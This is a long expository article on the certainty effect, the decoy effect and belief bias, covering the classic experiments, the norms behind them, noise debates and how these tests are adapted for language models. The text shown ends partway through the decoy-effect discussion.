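# The decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias in people, and how they became tests for language models

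## What the three biases are and what it takes to test for one

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments or choices from a stated norm, such as a rule of logic or an axiom of rational choice. Psychologists have catalogued many since the early 1970s, and the standard experiments on three of them were published between 1979 and 1983. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published their questions about lotteries, which test the certainty effect, in 1979. Huber, Payne and Puto tested the decoy effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982) by having business students choose between products. Evans, Barston and Pollard tested belief bias in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983) by having undergraduates judge arguments. All three experiments consist of written questions with short answers, so they are easy to give to a language model,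 the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers began giving psychology experiments to such models in 2022, and Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues combined these three in one test in *Instructed to Bias* (2023).

The certainty effect is the extra appeal of a sure outcome over a merely probable one. Suppose a shop offers a customer either a free modest voucher or a free scratch card that will very probably win a somewhat larger one. She takes the voucher. A month later, the shop offers her either a small chance of the modest voucher or a slightly smaller chance of the larger one. Both chances have been reduced in the same proportion from the first offer, but this time she chooses the chance of the larger voucher.

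The decoy effect occurs when adding a third option, worse than one of the original two, draws people towards the option it is worse than. Suppose a couple cannot decide between a flat near the station and a cheaper flat half an hour's walk away. The agent shows them a third flat, which is a little further from the station than the near flat and more expensive. They have no reason to rent it, since the near flat is better on both counts, but after seeing it they lean towards the near flat. Researchers call the near flat the target, the cheaper flat the competitor and the third flat the decoy.

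Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, whether or not the conclusion follows. "All sparrows are birds; some birds nest in hedges; therefore some sparrows nest in hedges" sounds reasonable to most readers. The conclusion may well be true, but it does not follow from the premises, because the birds that nest in hedges could all be wrens. The flaw is easier to see when an argument of the same form has an unbelievable conclusion, as in "All sparrows are birds; some birds are penguins; therefore some sparrows are penguins."

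### The norm behind each bias

None of the responses in these examples is obviously foolish, and whether they count as biased depends on the norm the experimenter judges them by.

The norm for the vouchers comes from expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice among risky options. On this theory, a person assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, according to how much she values it. She multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome and prefers the option with the largest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms can be represented as choosing this way. The axiom that matters here is independence. Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* defines it as the condition that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery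 between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z, given the same probability of Z. In the voucher example, X is the sure voucher, Y is the scratch card and Z is an empty envelope. Mixing the same large chance of an empty envelope into both gifts changed the customer's preference, which violates independence.

Independence allows her to prefer either the safe voucher or the card, provided she keeps that preference when both chances shrink. Some of the later literature blurs this. Itzhak and colleagues write that utility theory has rational agents choose the option with the highest expected value, which for a money lottery means its average payout. By that standard, a person who takes $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000 has made an error, because the gamble pays $3,200 on average. But under expected utility theory, she can take the sure sum without violating any axiom if the fourth thousand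 dollars adds little to what the first three are worth to her.

The independence axiom is itself disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as compelling in the abstract but notes that people often violate it without seeming irrational. The usual defence of someone like the customer is that getting nothing is worse when she could have had something for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists this sort of risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. Since a certainty effect is a departure from this particular axiom, a reader who rejects the axiom can accept the experimental result without calling it a bias.

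The example of the flats involves a different norm, regularity, under which adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. If four in ten couples would rent the near flat when two flats are on offer, no more than four in ten should rent it when a third is added. This is a weak requirement. Huber and colleagues quoted the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, who wrote in 1977 that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted. They also conceded that sensible people can violate it. For example, a diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu may order that dish once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. Her rule depends on the whole menu, so a new dish can change which of the others she will consider. Huber and colleagues looked for violations that did not depend on such a rule.

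Validity, the norm used to test for belief bias, is the least contested of the three norms. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Evans and colleagues told their students to assume that everything in the passage was true, and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Under those instructions, every question has a correct answer, and someone could grade the responses without knowing any psychology.

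A single choice cannot violate either of the norms for choices. Independence relates two preferences and regularity relates two probabilities, so a violation appears only as a pattern across questions. Someone who reports that he took the sure $3,000, or that he picked the near flat out of three, has given no evidence of bias, however many such answers he adds.

### Control and treatment

Experimenters therefore write questions in matched sets. The treatment set contains the feature thought to cause the bias, and the control set lacks it but is otherwise as similar as possible. For the decoy effect, the control offers the target and the competitor, and the treatment adds the decoy. For the certainty effect, the control offers two uncertain prizes, and the treatment raises the chances of both by the same factor until one prize is certain. Experimenters then measure the difference in how often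 people pick a given option in the two sets.

Testing for belief bias also requires a comparison, even though each question has a right answer. A student who accepts the hedge-nesting sparrows may have trusted the conclusion, or may simply be poor at logic. To separate the two, an experimenter can keep the form of the argument and change its subject. Evans and colleagues did this by swapping terms. From the premises that no cigarettes are inexpensive and some addictive things are inexpensive, it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which most people believe. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives an equally valid argument that some cigarettes are not addictive. An experimenter can also use invented words, so that the reader has no opinion about the conclusion. Itzhak and colleagues give an example in which all zint are thade and some thade are snaff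 things. If a person judges the zint argument correctly but gets the sparrow argument wrong, the mistake comes from belief rather than poor logic.

Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues survey psychological experiments on language models in *Machine Psychology* (2023), and suggest asking whether the behaviour in any such experiment could have another explanation. A good control rules out the most likely alternatives. The researchers also caution that failing to show a behaviour in one test is weak evidence that the underlying capacity or tendency is missing. People make mistakes on easy sums even though they can add, so linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion.

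In a between-subject design, different people answer the control and treatment questions, and the experimenter compares the two groups' averages. In a within-subject design, the same people answer both, one after the other. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) explains that the second design also has to assume that everyone stays for both rounds, that time alone does not change their answers, and that the effect of one round does not persist into the next. The last assumption is usually the hardest to satisfy, because people remember what they said, notice what the experimenter has changed, and try to be consistent. List reports that people in within-subject experiments generally behave more rationally and closer to standard economic theory than people who see only one condition.

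Huber and colleagues tested the decoy effect both within and between subjects. Ninety-three of their students repeated the task after two weeks with the decoys removed, and the target's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. Comparisons between separate groups of students showed a much stronger effect. Huber and colleagues attributed the difference to carryover, with students repeating the choices they remembered. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, in *Experimental methods* (2012), describe some studies in which the two designs agree and others in which they do not. Evans and colleagues chose a within-subject design and guarded against memory effects by varying the topic. A student who saw all four combinations of valid or invalid arguments and believable or unbelievable conclusions read about a different topic each time.

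In a between-subject experiment, people are randomly assigned to choose with or without the decoy. If a larger share of the group with the decoy picks the target, the decoy must affect some people's choices. But each person sees only one version of the choice, so the experiment cannot identify those people or show that anyone chose inconsistently.

### Language models and their training

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the model selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The text the user supplies is called the prompt.

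Developers build such a program in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, to make it better at predicting the next token across a very large body of text. *RLP* (2025), which proposes an addition to this stage, describes next-token prediction as the standard objective. A pretrained model continues documents, and a question in a document is often followed by another question, so the model may respond to a question with another one instead of an answer. Itzhak and colleagues had this problem when they first tried to get pretrained models to make choices.

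In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on prompts paired with good responses, which makes it much more likely to do what a prompt asks. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they like better. Developers use these judgments to train a separate reward model, which estimates how much people would like a response, and then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher estimates. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that fine-tuning on examples shows a model good answers, while reinforcement learning gives feedback on the answers it produces. Human preferences thus shape the model directly, which is one reason to ask whether human biases do too.

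More recent training often replaces the reward model with a rule that checks a response against a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) and *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) both describe this method. Such a rule can check whether a model has judged a syllogism correctly, but it can't check a single choice between two flats, because that choice has no reference answer.

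The same difference affects how researchers write prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt first gives several examples with answers so that the model can pick up the format and the task. Examples of syllogisms can include correct answers, but choices between lotteries or products have no correct answer, and an example in which someone picks the target may push the model towards it. Itzhak and colleagues mostly used zero-shot prompts for this reason.

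### From students to a text model

When a question written for students is adapted for a language model, it must keep whatever makes the norm apply. In a test of the certainty effect, the two pairs of chances must keep the same ratio. In a test of the decoy effect, the decoy must still be worse than one option but not the other, and in a test of belief bias, the argument must keep its form. Many other details, such as the six-pack of beer at $2.20 in Huber and colleagues' materials, can be changed, and some should be. Published test items may also be in a model's training text, so a familiar answer could come from recall. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological testing on language models, lists this among the threats to any such study.

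Carryover between questions is easy to avoid with a language model. If each question is asked in a fresh prompt and the weights stay fixed, the control question can't affect the answer to the treatment question, so one model can answer both. But one model doesn't provide the variety of answers that a group of students does. If it always picks the most probable token, a hundred repetitions of a prompt amount to one observation, so the variety has to come from questions with different products, prices and phrasings.

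Small changes in wording or format that a student would hardly notice can alter a language model's answers. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences that GPT models had shown, and cites work in which trivial format changes shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An experimenter who changes the wording even slightly between control and treatment may therefore be measuring the effect of the wording instead of the bias.

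What a model's choices show also depends on what a preference is. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take a preference to be a judgment that explains how someone chooses. Many economists use the word only to represent patterns of choice. The economists' notion applies easily to a language model, since a pattern of answers either satisfies regularity or does not. The philosophers' notion requires evidence about what produces the answers, and Lin objects that researchers in much of the field infer this from answers that look human.

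## The certainty effect in lottery choices, from Allais to Kahneman and Tversky

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a set of lottery choices to show that reasonable people would violate the independence axiom. He presented them to economists at a conference in Paris in 1952 and published them in 1953. Allais wrote in francs, but the best-known example is usually retold in dollars. A person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a lottery that gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

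These answers conflict with independence because the two choices differ only in a part that both options share. The sure million amounts to an 89% chance of $1 million plus an 11% chance of $1 million, and the lottery also contains an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing that shared part with an 89% chance of nothing turns the first choice into the second. Under independence, the shared part makes no difference, so someone who takes the sure million should also take the 11% chance. Economists call this violation the Allais paradox, or the common consequence effect.

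Allais's other example is a common-ratio pair, meaning two choices in which the second multiplies every winning probability of the first by the same fraction, here one hundredth. A person may prefer 100 million francs for certain to a 98% chance of 500 million, yet prefer a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022, *How common is the common-ratio effect?*).

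Allais blamed the axiom for the conflict, because he thought people had good reason to assess a lottery as a whole. His audience dismissed the example as an irregularity, and it attracted little attention until the late 1970s, when researchers began to treat it as evidence about how people actually choose.

### Kahneman and Tversky's problems

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave choices of this kind to Israeli students and university faculty. For each problem, respondents saw two options and the question "Which of the following would you prefer?" The prizes were imaginary sums in Israeli pounds, although later authors usually retell the problems in dollars. The sums were far smaller than Allais's, with 3,000 pounds being about the median family's monthly net income. Respondents answered anonymously and read in the instructions that no answer was correct. Each booklet held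 at most a dozen problems. Kahneman and Tversky varied their order and swapped the left and right positions of the options.

| Problem | Safer option, and share choosing it | Riskier option, and share choosing it | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 for certain: 82% | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing: 18% | 72 |
| 2 | 34% chance of 2,400: 17% | 33% chance of 2,500: 83% | 72 |
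| 3 | 3,000 for certain: 80% | 80% chance of 4,000: 20% | 95 |
| 4 | 25% chance of 3,000: 35% | 20% chance of 4,000: 65% | 95 |

Problems 1 and 2 adapt the Allais paradox to moderate sums. Problem 2 is Problem 1 with a 66% chance of winning 2,400 removed from both options. 61% of respondents chose the majority option in both problems, a pair of choices that violates independence.

Problems 3 and 4 are a common-ratio pair, in which the winning chances in Problem 4 are a quarter of those in Problem 3. Kahneman and Tversky reported that over half the respondents violated expected utility theory in every such pair, but for this one they did not publish how many people gave each combination of answers. Since 80% took the sure 3,000 in Problem 3 and 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000 in Problem 4, at least 45% must have done both. Blavatskyy and colleagues report that the raw data are lost, so the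 exact figure can no longer be calculated.

The pattern did not depend on these particular amounts. Kahneman and Tversky had found it in a 1977 technical report, also titled *Prospect Theory*, when people chose between a sure 750 Israeli pounds, then worth about $90, and an 80% chance of 1,000. It also appeared when the prizes were holidays. Of 72 respondents in the 1979 article, 78% preferred a sure week in England to a 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy. When the chances were 10% for the week and 5% for the tour, 67% preferred the tour. Groups at the universities of Stockholm and Michigan answered some of the problems in much the same way as the Israelis.

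### Why no utility function fits

Write u(x) for the utility of winning x. A utility scale, like a temperature scale, has no natural zero, so setting u(0) = 0 changes none of the choices that the theory predicts. For someone who prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000,

u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000).

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000).

The left side is now the expected utility of a 25% chance of 3,000, and the right side is the expected utility of a 20% chance of 4,000, so she must prefer the 25% chance. Preferring the 20% chance would require the opposite inequality, and no values of u(3,000) and u(4,000) satisfy both. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the utility function, so it applies to both cautious people and gamblers.

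Someone who takes the sure 3,000 can still satisfy the theory, even though the gamble pays 3,200 on average. If her utility is the square root of the sum she wins, for example, the sure 3,000 has a utility of 54.8 and the gamble has an expected utility of 50.6, so she takes the sure sum. In Problem 4, the chance of 3,000 has an expected utility of 13.7 and the chance of 4,000 has 12.6, so she chooses the 3,000 again. Someone whose utility is proportional to money chooses the gamble on 4,000 both times, which also satisfies the theory.

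### What the other problems rule out

People also switch in common-ratio pairs that contain no sure option. In Problem 7, 86% of 66 respondents preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000. In Problem 8, the chances were 0.2% and 0.1%, and 73% preferred the chance of 6,000. A drop in the safer option's share across a common-ratio pair is therefore evidence of a certainty effect only if one of the options was certain. In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky used a separate name, the possibility effect, for switching when the chances become tiny.

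People's choices between lotteries depend on how the lotteries are described as well as on their probabilities. In Problem 10, Kahneman and Tversky described a two-stage game. It had a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize, and a 25% chance of going on to a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Players had to choose before the game began. The overall chances were the same as in Problem 4, a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, yet 78% of 141 respondents chose the 3,000 option. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people ignored the first stage because it was the same for both options, and answered as if they faced Problem 3.

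People might show the original pattern simply because they dislike variable outcomes, and the options differ less in variability when the chances are smaller. To test this, Kahneman and Tversky turned the gains into losses. A sure loss of 3,000 is less variable and smaller on average than an 80% chance of losing 4,000, so anyone who simply dislikes variability should choose it. But 92% of the 95 respondents preferred the gamble. When the chances were divided by four, 58% preferred a 25% chance of losing 3,000 to a 20% chance of losing 4,000. Certainty had made the gain more attractive, and it also made the loss more unpleasant.

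Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that people avoid options that could leave them with nothing. In Problem 3, the sure 3,000 is both the only certain option and the only one that always pays something. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) separated the two explanations by adding a choice in which neither option is certain but only one can pay nothing. Their laboratory experiments support an aversion to receiving nothing, and they call the evidence for a certainty effect "weak to nonexistent". If they are right, the switch between Problems 3 and 4 still violates independence, but calling it a certainty effect misstates its cause.

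### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, changes the expected utility formula in two places. People value gains and losses from their current position rather than their total wealth, and they multiply each value by a decision weight rather than a probability. A chance p of winning x is worth w(p) × v(x), where v(x) is the value of the gain and w(p) is the decision weight. The weight is 0 for an impossible outcome and 1 for a certain one. Between these, it is above p when p is small and below p when p is moderate or large, so it rises steeply just before certainty.

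A person who values lotteries this way will switch between Problems 3 and 4 whenever

w(0.80) / w(1) < v(3,000) / v(4,000) < w(0.20) / w(0.25).

If weights equalled probabilities, both outer ratios would be 0.80, and the ratio of values could not lie between them. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that, for a fixed ratio of probabilities, the ratio of their weights is closer to 1 when the probabilities are low than when they are high. The outer ratios then differ, so the ratio of values can lie between them.

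In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford each make a long series of choices between lotteries and sure amounts, then fitted curves to the answers. For gains, they used v(x) = x^a for value and w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c) for probability weight. The median estimates were a = 0.88 and c = 0.61, which give the following values for Problems 3 and 4.

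| Option | Decision weight | Value of the prize | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1.000 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.607 | 1,478 | 898 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.291 | 1,148 | 334 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.261 | 1,478 | 386 |

The sure 3,000 ranks higher in the first comparison and the chance of 4,000 ranks higher in the second, as in the experiment. Cutting the probability by a fifth removes 39% of the decision weight when the cut is from 100% to 80%, but only 10% when it is from 25% to 20%.

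These estimates do not fit Problem 7. They give the 45% chance of 6,000 a slightly higher value than the 90% chance of 3,000 (835 against 817), but only 14% of respondents chose the riskier gamble. The 1992 students were different people choosing among smaller sums, so there is no reason to expect their median to fit every earlier problem.

The 1992 version of the theory also fixed a flaw in how the theory combined outcomes. Take a lottery with ten slightly different prizes, all just under $100, each with a 10% chance. The formula above gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.186, so weighting each prize separately would make the weights add up to 1.86. The lottery would seem better than a sure $100, though it can never pay that much. The 1979 theory avoided such results by covering only lotteries with at most two non-zero outcomes and by assuming that people discard an option that is plainly worse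 than another. In the 1992 cumulative version, the weight of a gain is the weight of the chance of winning at least that much, minus the weight of the chance of winning more. The weights in a lottery with no losses therefore add up to 1. Tversky and Kahneman also allowed different weights for gains and losses, and extended the theory to any number of outcomes and to events whose probabilities nobody has stated. For a lottery with a single prize, the formula is the same as before, so the explanation of Problems 3 and 4 did not change.

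Prospect theory describes people's choices without defending them. Kahneman and Tversky called some of its consequences unacceptable as norms, and wrote in 1979 that people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them. Their earlier report gives some reason to doubt this for the Allais paradox. In it, they cited a study by Slovic and Tversky and noted that many people kept their answers even after an experimenter showed them the conflict with the axioms.

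### How often the effect appears

In 2020, Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 problems in many countries and again found most of the original patterns. Because their study reused Kahneman and Tversky's questions, it cannot show how much the result depends on that choice of questions. Two reviews of experiments with other prizes and probabilities address this question.

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It appeared in 38 of the experiments (47%), while 27 showed no effect and 16 showed the reverse. The same three economists also reviewed common-ratio experiments, covering 143 designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of answers. They found the usual effect in 85 designs (59%), none in 43 (30%) and the reverse in 15 (10%).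 For that review, they included only designs in which the same people answered both questions and one option was certain. In each design they compared how many people switched in the usual direction with how many switched in the opposite direction, since random mistakes alone might be expected to produce about as many of each.

The usual switch was more common when the experimenter scaled the probabilities down further and when the smaller prize was close to the larger one. Changing the scaling factor from a quarter, the median, to Allais's one hundredth raised the switch's predicted frequency by about 13 percentage points. Stating the chances as simple probabilities, rather than as frequencies or a lottery in several stages, raised it by 21 points. Many of the articles had other purposes, such as comparing groups with individuals or studying smokers, so the reviewers saw little reason to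 expect selective publication of positive results. But they cautioned that if researchers had largely used designs that favour the effect, other designs would have produced a different overall count.

The effect of prize size depended on whether the prizes were real. When the prizes were small, people who played for real money and people who only imagined it gave similar answers. The usual switch became two or three points more common with each tenfold increase in imaginary prizes. With each tenfold increase in real prizes, it became about 12 points less common, because more people answered consistently with expected utility theory. The estimate for real prizes is weak, because it stops being statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same country. The real prizes were also modest, with a median top prize of $34 against $123 for the imaginary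 ones, and the studies with very large prizes never paid them.

Tversky and Kahneman had argued in 1992 that paying participants makes no important difference. They pointed out that experimenters had found every major violation of expected utility theory, including the common-ratio effect, with and without payment. In one of their own tests of the Allais pattern, 98 Stanford students chose between bets on a football game, and a random tenth of them received real payouts. The most common pair of answers, which 46% gave, violated independence. They also cited an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Those students still overvalued small chances of winning, as prospect theory predicts, and on average put the cash value of a 5% chance at about three times its expected payout. But they showed little aversion to risk when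 the chance of winning was moderate or high, as it is in the choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. The Beijing result therefore supports the theory's account of small probabilities more than its account of certainty.

### Whether noise could produce the effect

People sometimes give different answers to the same question, and this inconsistency alone can look like a common-ratio effect. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argue in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024) that existing experiments therefore reveal little about people's underlying preferences without strong assumptions about this noise.

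The algebra above shows how this could happen. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by 0.25 preserves its direction but shrinks the difference between them to a quarter of its size. Suppose a woman who follows expected utility theory prefers the sure 3,000, but random disturbances in her judgment lead her to take it only 80% of the time. Disturbances of the same size will change her answer more often in Problem 4, where the two options are closer in utility. Under the logistic formula that economists often use for such disturbances, she takes the 25% chance of 3,000 only 59% of the time. An experimenter comparing the two percentages would report a common-ratio effect, although the woman's underlying preference never changed.

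Noise of this sort can lower the safer option's share towards 50% but not below it, and in Problem 4 the share was 35%. A looser assumption can explain that result. Suppose 70% of people truly prefer the 3,000 in both problems, 30% truly prefer the 4,000 in both, and everyone chooses what they truly prefer at least half the time. In Problem 3, all of the larger group and a third of the smaller group might choose the sure 3,000, for a total of 80%. In Problem 4, half of the larger group and none of the smaller group might choose the 25% chance of 3,000, for a total of 35%. These figures exactly match Kahneman and Tversky's, even though everyone's true preferences satisfy expected utility theory. Most of the 143 designs in the common-ratio review are compatible with noise this flexible.

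McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked for valuations instead of choices. A participant states the sure sum that she finds as good as, say, an 80% chance of $30. She also states the sum for which a 25% chance of winning it is as good as a 20% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory the two sums are equal, and a common-ratio preference makes the second larger. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no systematic difference in that direction. Individuals varied a good deal, and those whose valuations showed the effect were more likely to show it in their choices too.

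Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object to both the noise model and the remedy. They argue that adding separate noise to the utility of each lottery violates the independence axiom, so it is a poor model of someone who satisfies that axiom. If the noise is instead in how much a person values each sum of money at a given moment, dividing the chances by four also divides the noise by four. The two percentages should then be equal, and a fall from 80% to 59% would be evidence against expected utility theory after all.

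Their objection to valuations is that converting noisy utilities into money can distort averages. A risk-averse person's utility rises more slowly as sums grow, so an upward error in utility adds more money to her stated sum than an equal downward error takes away. The average sums in the two tasks can therefore differ even if she follows expected utility theory. McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also compare how many people state a higher sum in each task. That comparison avoids the distortion, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that it can mislead when a person's errors in the two tasks are related in certain ways.

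They recommend counting a common-ratio effect only when the majority switches, as it did in Problems 3 and 4. Ordinary noise like that in the 80% and 59% example cannot make the majority switch. By this standard, Echenique and Tserenjigmid find the effect in 41% of the 143 designs and its reverse in 7%. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, each occurs in 10%. The flexible noise that reproduces Kahneman and Tversky's figures could still explain a majority switch, but a test that allows for that much noise almost never detects a violation. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated people who follow prospect theory, that test rejected expected utility theory in 3 of 10,000 runs, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

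Other experiments also make it risky to draw conclusions about choices from valuations. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, found that responses to common-ratio lotteries differ systematically depending on whether people choose between them, price them or rate how happy they would be with them. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, addressed noise with a method that does not assume any particular model of noise or behaviour. In new experimental data, they found systematic preferences behind both the common-ratio effect and the Allais paradox, and concluded that noise cannot explain these preferences. Together with the majority switches, this evidence supports real preferences over noise alone as the explanation for some lottery choices, but not for every common-ratio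 pair.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what a person who follows prospect theory exactly would choose for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, and even for this person the common-ratio pattern appeared in only 383 (10.5%). In all 383, the sure sum was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the gamble's average payout. Kahneman and Tversky's sure sum of 3,000 is 0.94 times their gamble's average payout of 3,200, so anyone who reuses their amounts, with students or with language models, is testing for the effect in the narrow range where prospect theory predicts it.

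## The decoy effect in product choices and the dispute over its reach

A standard forecasting rule around 1980 was that a new product takes customers from existing products in proportion to their market shares. If two beers hold 40% and 60% of a market and a new beer captures 20%, the first two fall to 32% and 48%. Many researchers preferred the similarity hypothesis, under which a new product takes disproportionately more from the products most like it. If the new beer is much like the one with 40%, that beer might fall to 25% and the other only to 55%.

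The rules differ on which beer loses more, but under both of them neither beer gains. This shared assumption is regularity, which Huber and colleagues expressed as an inequality:

P(x; S) ≥ P(x; T).

Here S is a set of options, T is a larger set that contains everything in S, and P(x; S) is the probability that someone choosing from S picks x. Luce knew of no test that had contradicted regularity, so a repeatable violation would count against most existing models of choice. Huber and colleagues looked for such a violation by adding a kind of option that earlier experimenters had mostly left out.

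One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A decoy is asymmetrically dominated, meaning that the target dominates it but the competitor does not. Luce had limited his model to sets without dominated options, and it seemed reasonable that people would discard such an option and then choose as if they had never seen it. In ordinary tests, many people chose the new option, which could hide a smaller gain for one of the others. Almost no one chooses a decoy, so any such gain should be visible.

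Decoys are also a problem for models that give each option a single score and calculate choice probabilities from the distance between scores. If nobody picks the decoy over the target, the decoy must lie infinitely far below the target. But some people would pick the decoy over the competitor, and some would pick the competitor over the target, so the distances between those pairs must be finite. Their sum is the distance between the decoy and the target, which must therefore be finite too, a contradiction.

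If nobody chooses the decoy, any change in the other two shares violates regularity, because one of them must have risen. Huber and colleagues therefore predicted more specifically that the target's share would rise. Since the target is usually the option most like the decoy, this result would also be the opposite of what the similarity hypothesis predicts.

### The 1982 experiment

The 153 participants, all graduate or undergraduate business students, answered questions about six product classes. Every option had two attributes: price and quality for beer, ride quality and fuel economy for cars, driving time and food quality for restaurants, chance and prize for lotteries, developing time and colour fidelity for instant film, and distortion and reliability for televisions. For beer, students saw the price of a six-pack and an average quality rating out of 100 from a blind taste test, and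 were asked to choose using only that information.

In one version, the target cost $1.80 and had a quality of 50, while the competitor cost $2.60 and had a quality of 70. Huber and colleagues described four places to put the decoy.

| Placement | Decoy's price | Decoy's quality | Effect on the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | $1.80 | 40 | Widens the spread of quality from 20 points to 30 |
| Extreme range | $1.80 | 30 | Widens the spread of quality from 20 points to 40 |
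| Frequency | $2.20 | 50 | Adds a price between the other two |
| Range and frequency | $2.20 | 40 | Widens the spread of quality to 30 and adds a price |

The target dominates all four decoys, but the competitor dominates none of them because every decoy costs less than $2.60. Other students saw the roles reversed, with the $2.60 beer as the target and a decoy that cost $3.00 with a quality of 70, or $2.60 with a quality of 60. Four randomly assigned groups of students each saw a different decoy in each product class, which made 24 tests.

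Students picked the decoy about 2% of the time. The target's share was higher with the decoy than without it in 18 of the 24 tests, and the average gain was 9.2 percentage points. For example, the share choosing the $1.80 beer rose from 43% to 63% when the decoy had a quality of 40 and the same price, but fell to 35% when the decoy had that quality and cost $2.20. In each row of the table below, the first two gains are for tests where the first option was the target, and the last two are for tests where the second was.

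| Product class | Split without a decoy | Target's gain in each test, in points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 75–25 | +12, +8, +7, +37 | 16.0 |
| Cars | 44–56 | +22, +8, +11, +11 | 13.0 |
| Restaurants | 30–70 | −9, +13, +21, +17 | 10.5 |
| Beer | 43–57 | +20, −8, +18, +10 | 10.0 |
| Film | 24–76 | −4, −5, +8, +16 | 3.8 |
| Lotteries | 75–25 | +6, −7, +16, −7 | 2.0 |

The effect was weakest for lotteries, where the target lost share in two of the four tests. In their July 1981 draft, Huber and colleagues pooled the decoy placements for each target and reported that the target's share rose by 7 points on average but fell by half a point for lotteries.

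The average gain was 13 points for each of the two range placements, 8 for the combined placement and a statistically insignificant 4 for the frequency placement. This ranking is based on few tests, and the placements were not spread evenly over the products. The extreme range decoy was used in only four tests, which covered lotteries, film and televisions. One of the television tests produced the 37-point gain, and the other three tests averaged about 6 points. The combined placement also had four tests, all with beer, cars or restaurants, so the choice of products could explain part of the difference in average gain between these two placements.

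The shares without a decoy came from 102 students who were retested two weeks later, so memories of their earlier answers could have affected this baseline. But for each product, two of the four groups had seen a decoy that favoured one option and two had seen a decoy that favoured the other, so these effects should roughly cancel out.

They would not cancel out when each student's two answers are compared, and this comparison showed a small effect. In 69 of 552 pairs, students chose the target with the decoy and the competitor without it, while in 40 they did the opposite. This difference was statistically significant, but its significance became marginal when Huber and colleagues added to the 40 another 8 pairs in which students chose the decoy when it was available and the target when it was not.

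### Why an inferior option might help

The range placements could work by making the difference in quality look smaller. The competitor's quality is 20 points above the target's, which is the whole spread when only those two beers are on offer. A decoy with a quality of 40 makes it two-thirds of the spread, and one with a quality of 30 makes it half. If this were the main cause, the extreme decoy should have the larger effect, but both produced an average gain of 13 points. Huber and colleagues concluded that range alone was not enough to explain the effect. The frequency placement could draw attention to price, or make the 80-cent difference feel larger by putting another beer between the two prices. Its gain of 4 points gives this idea little support.

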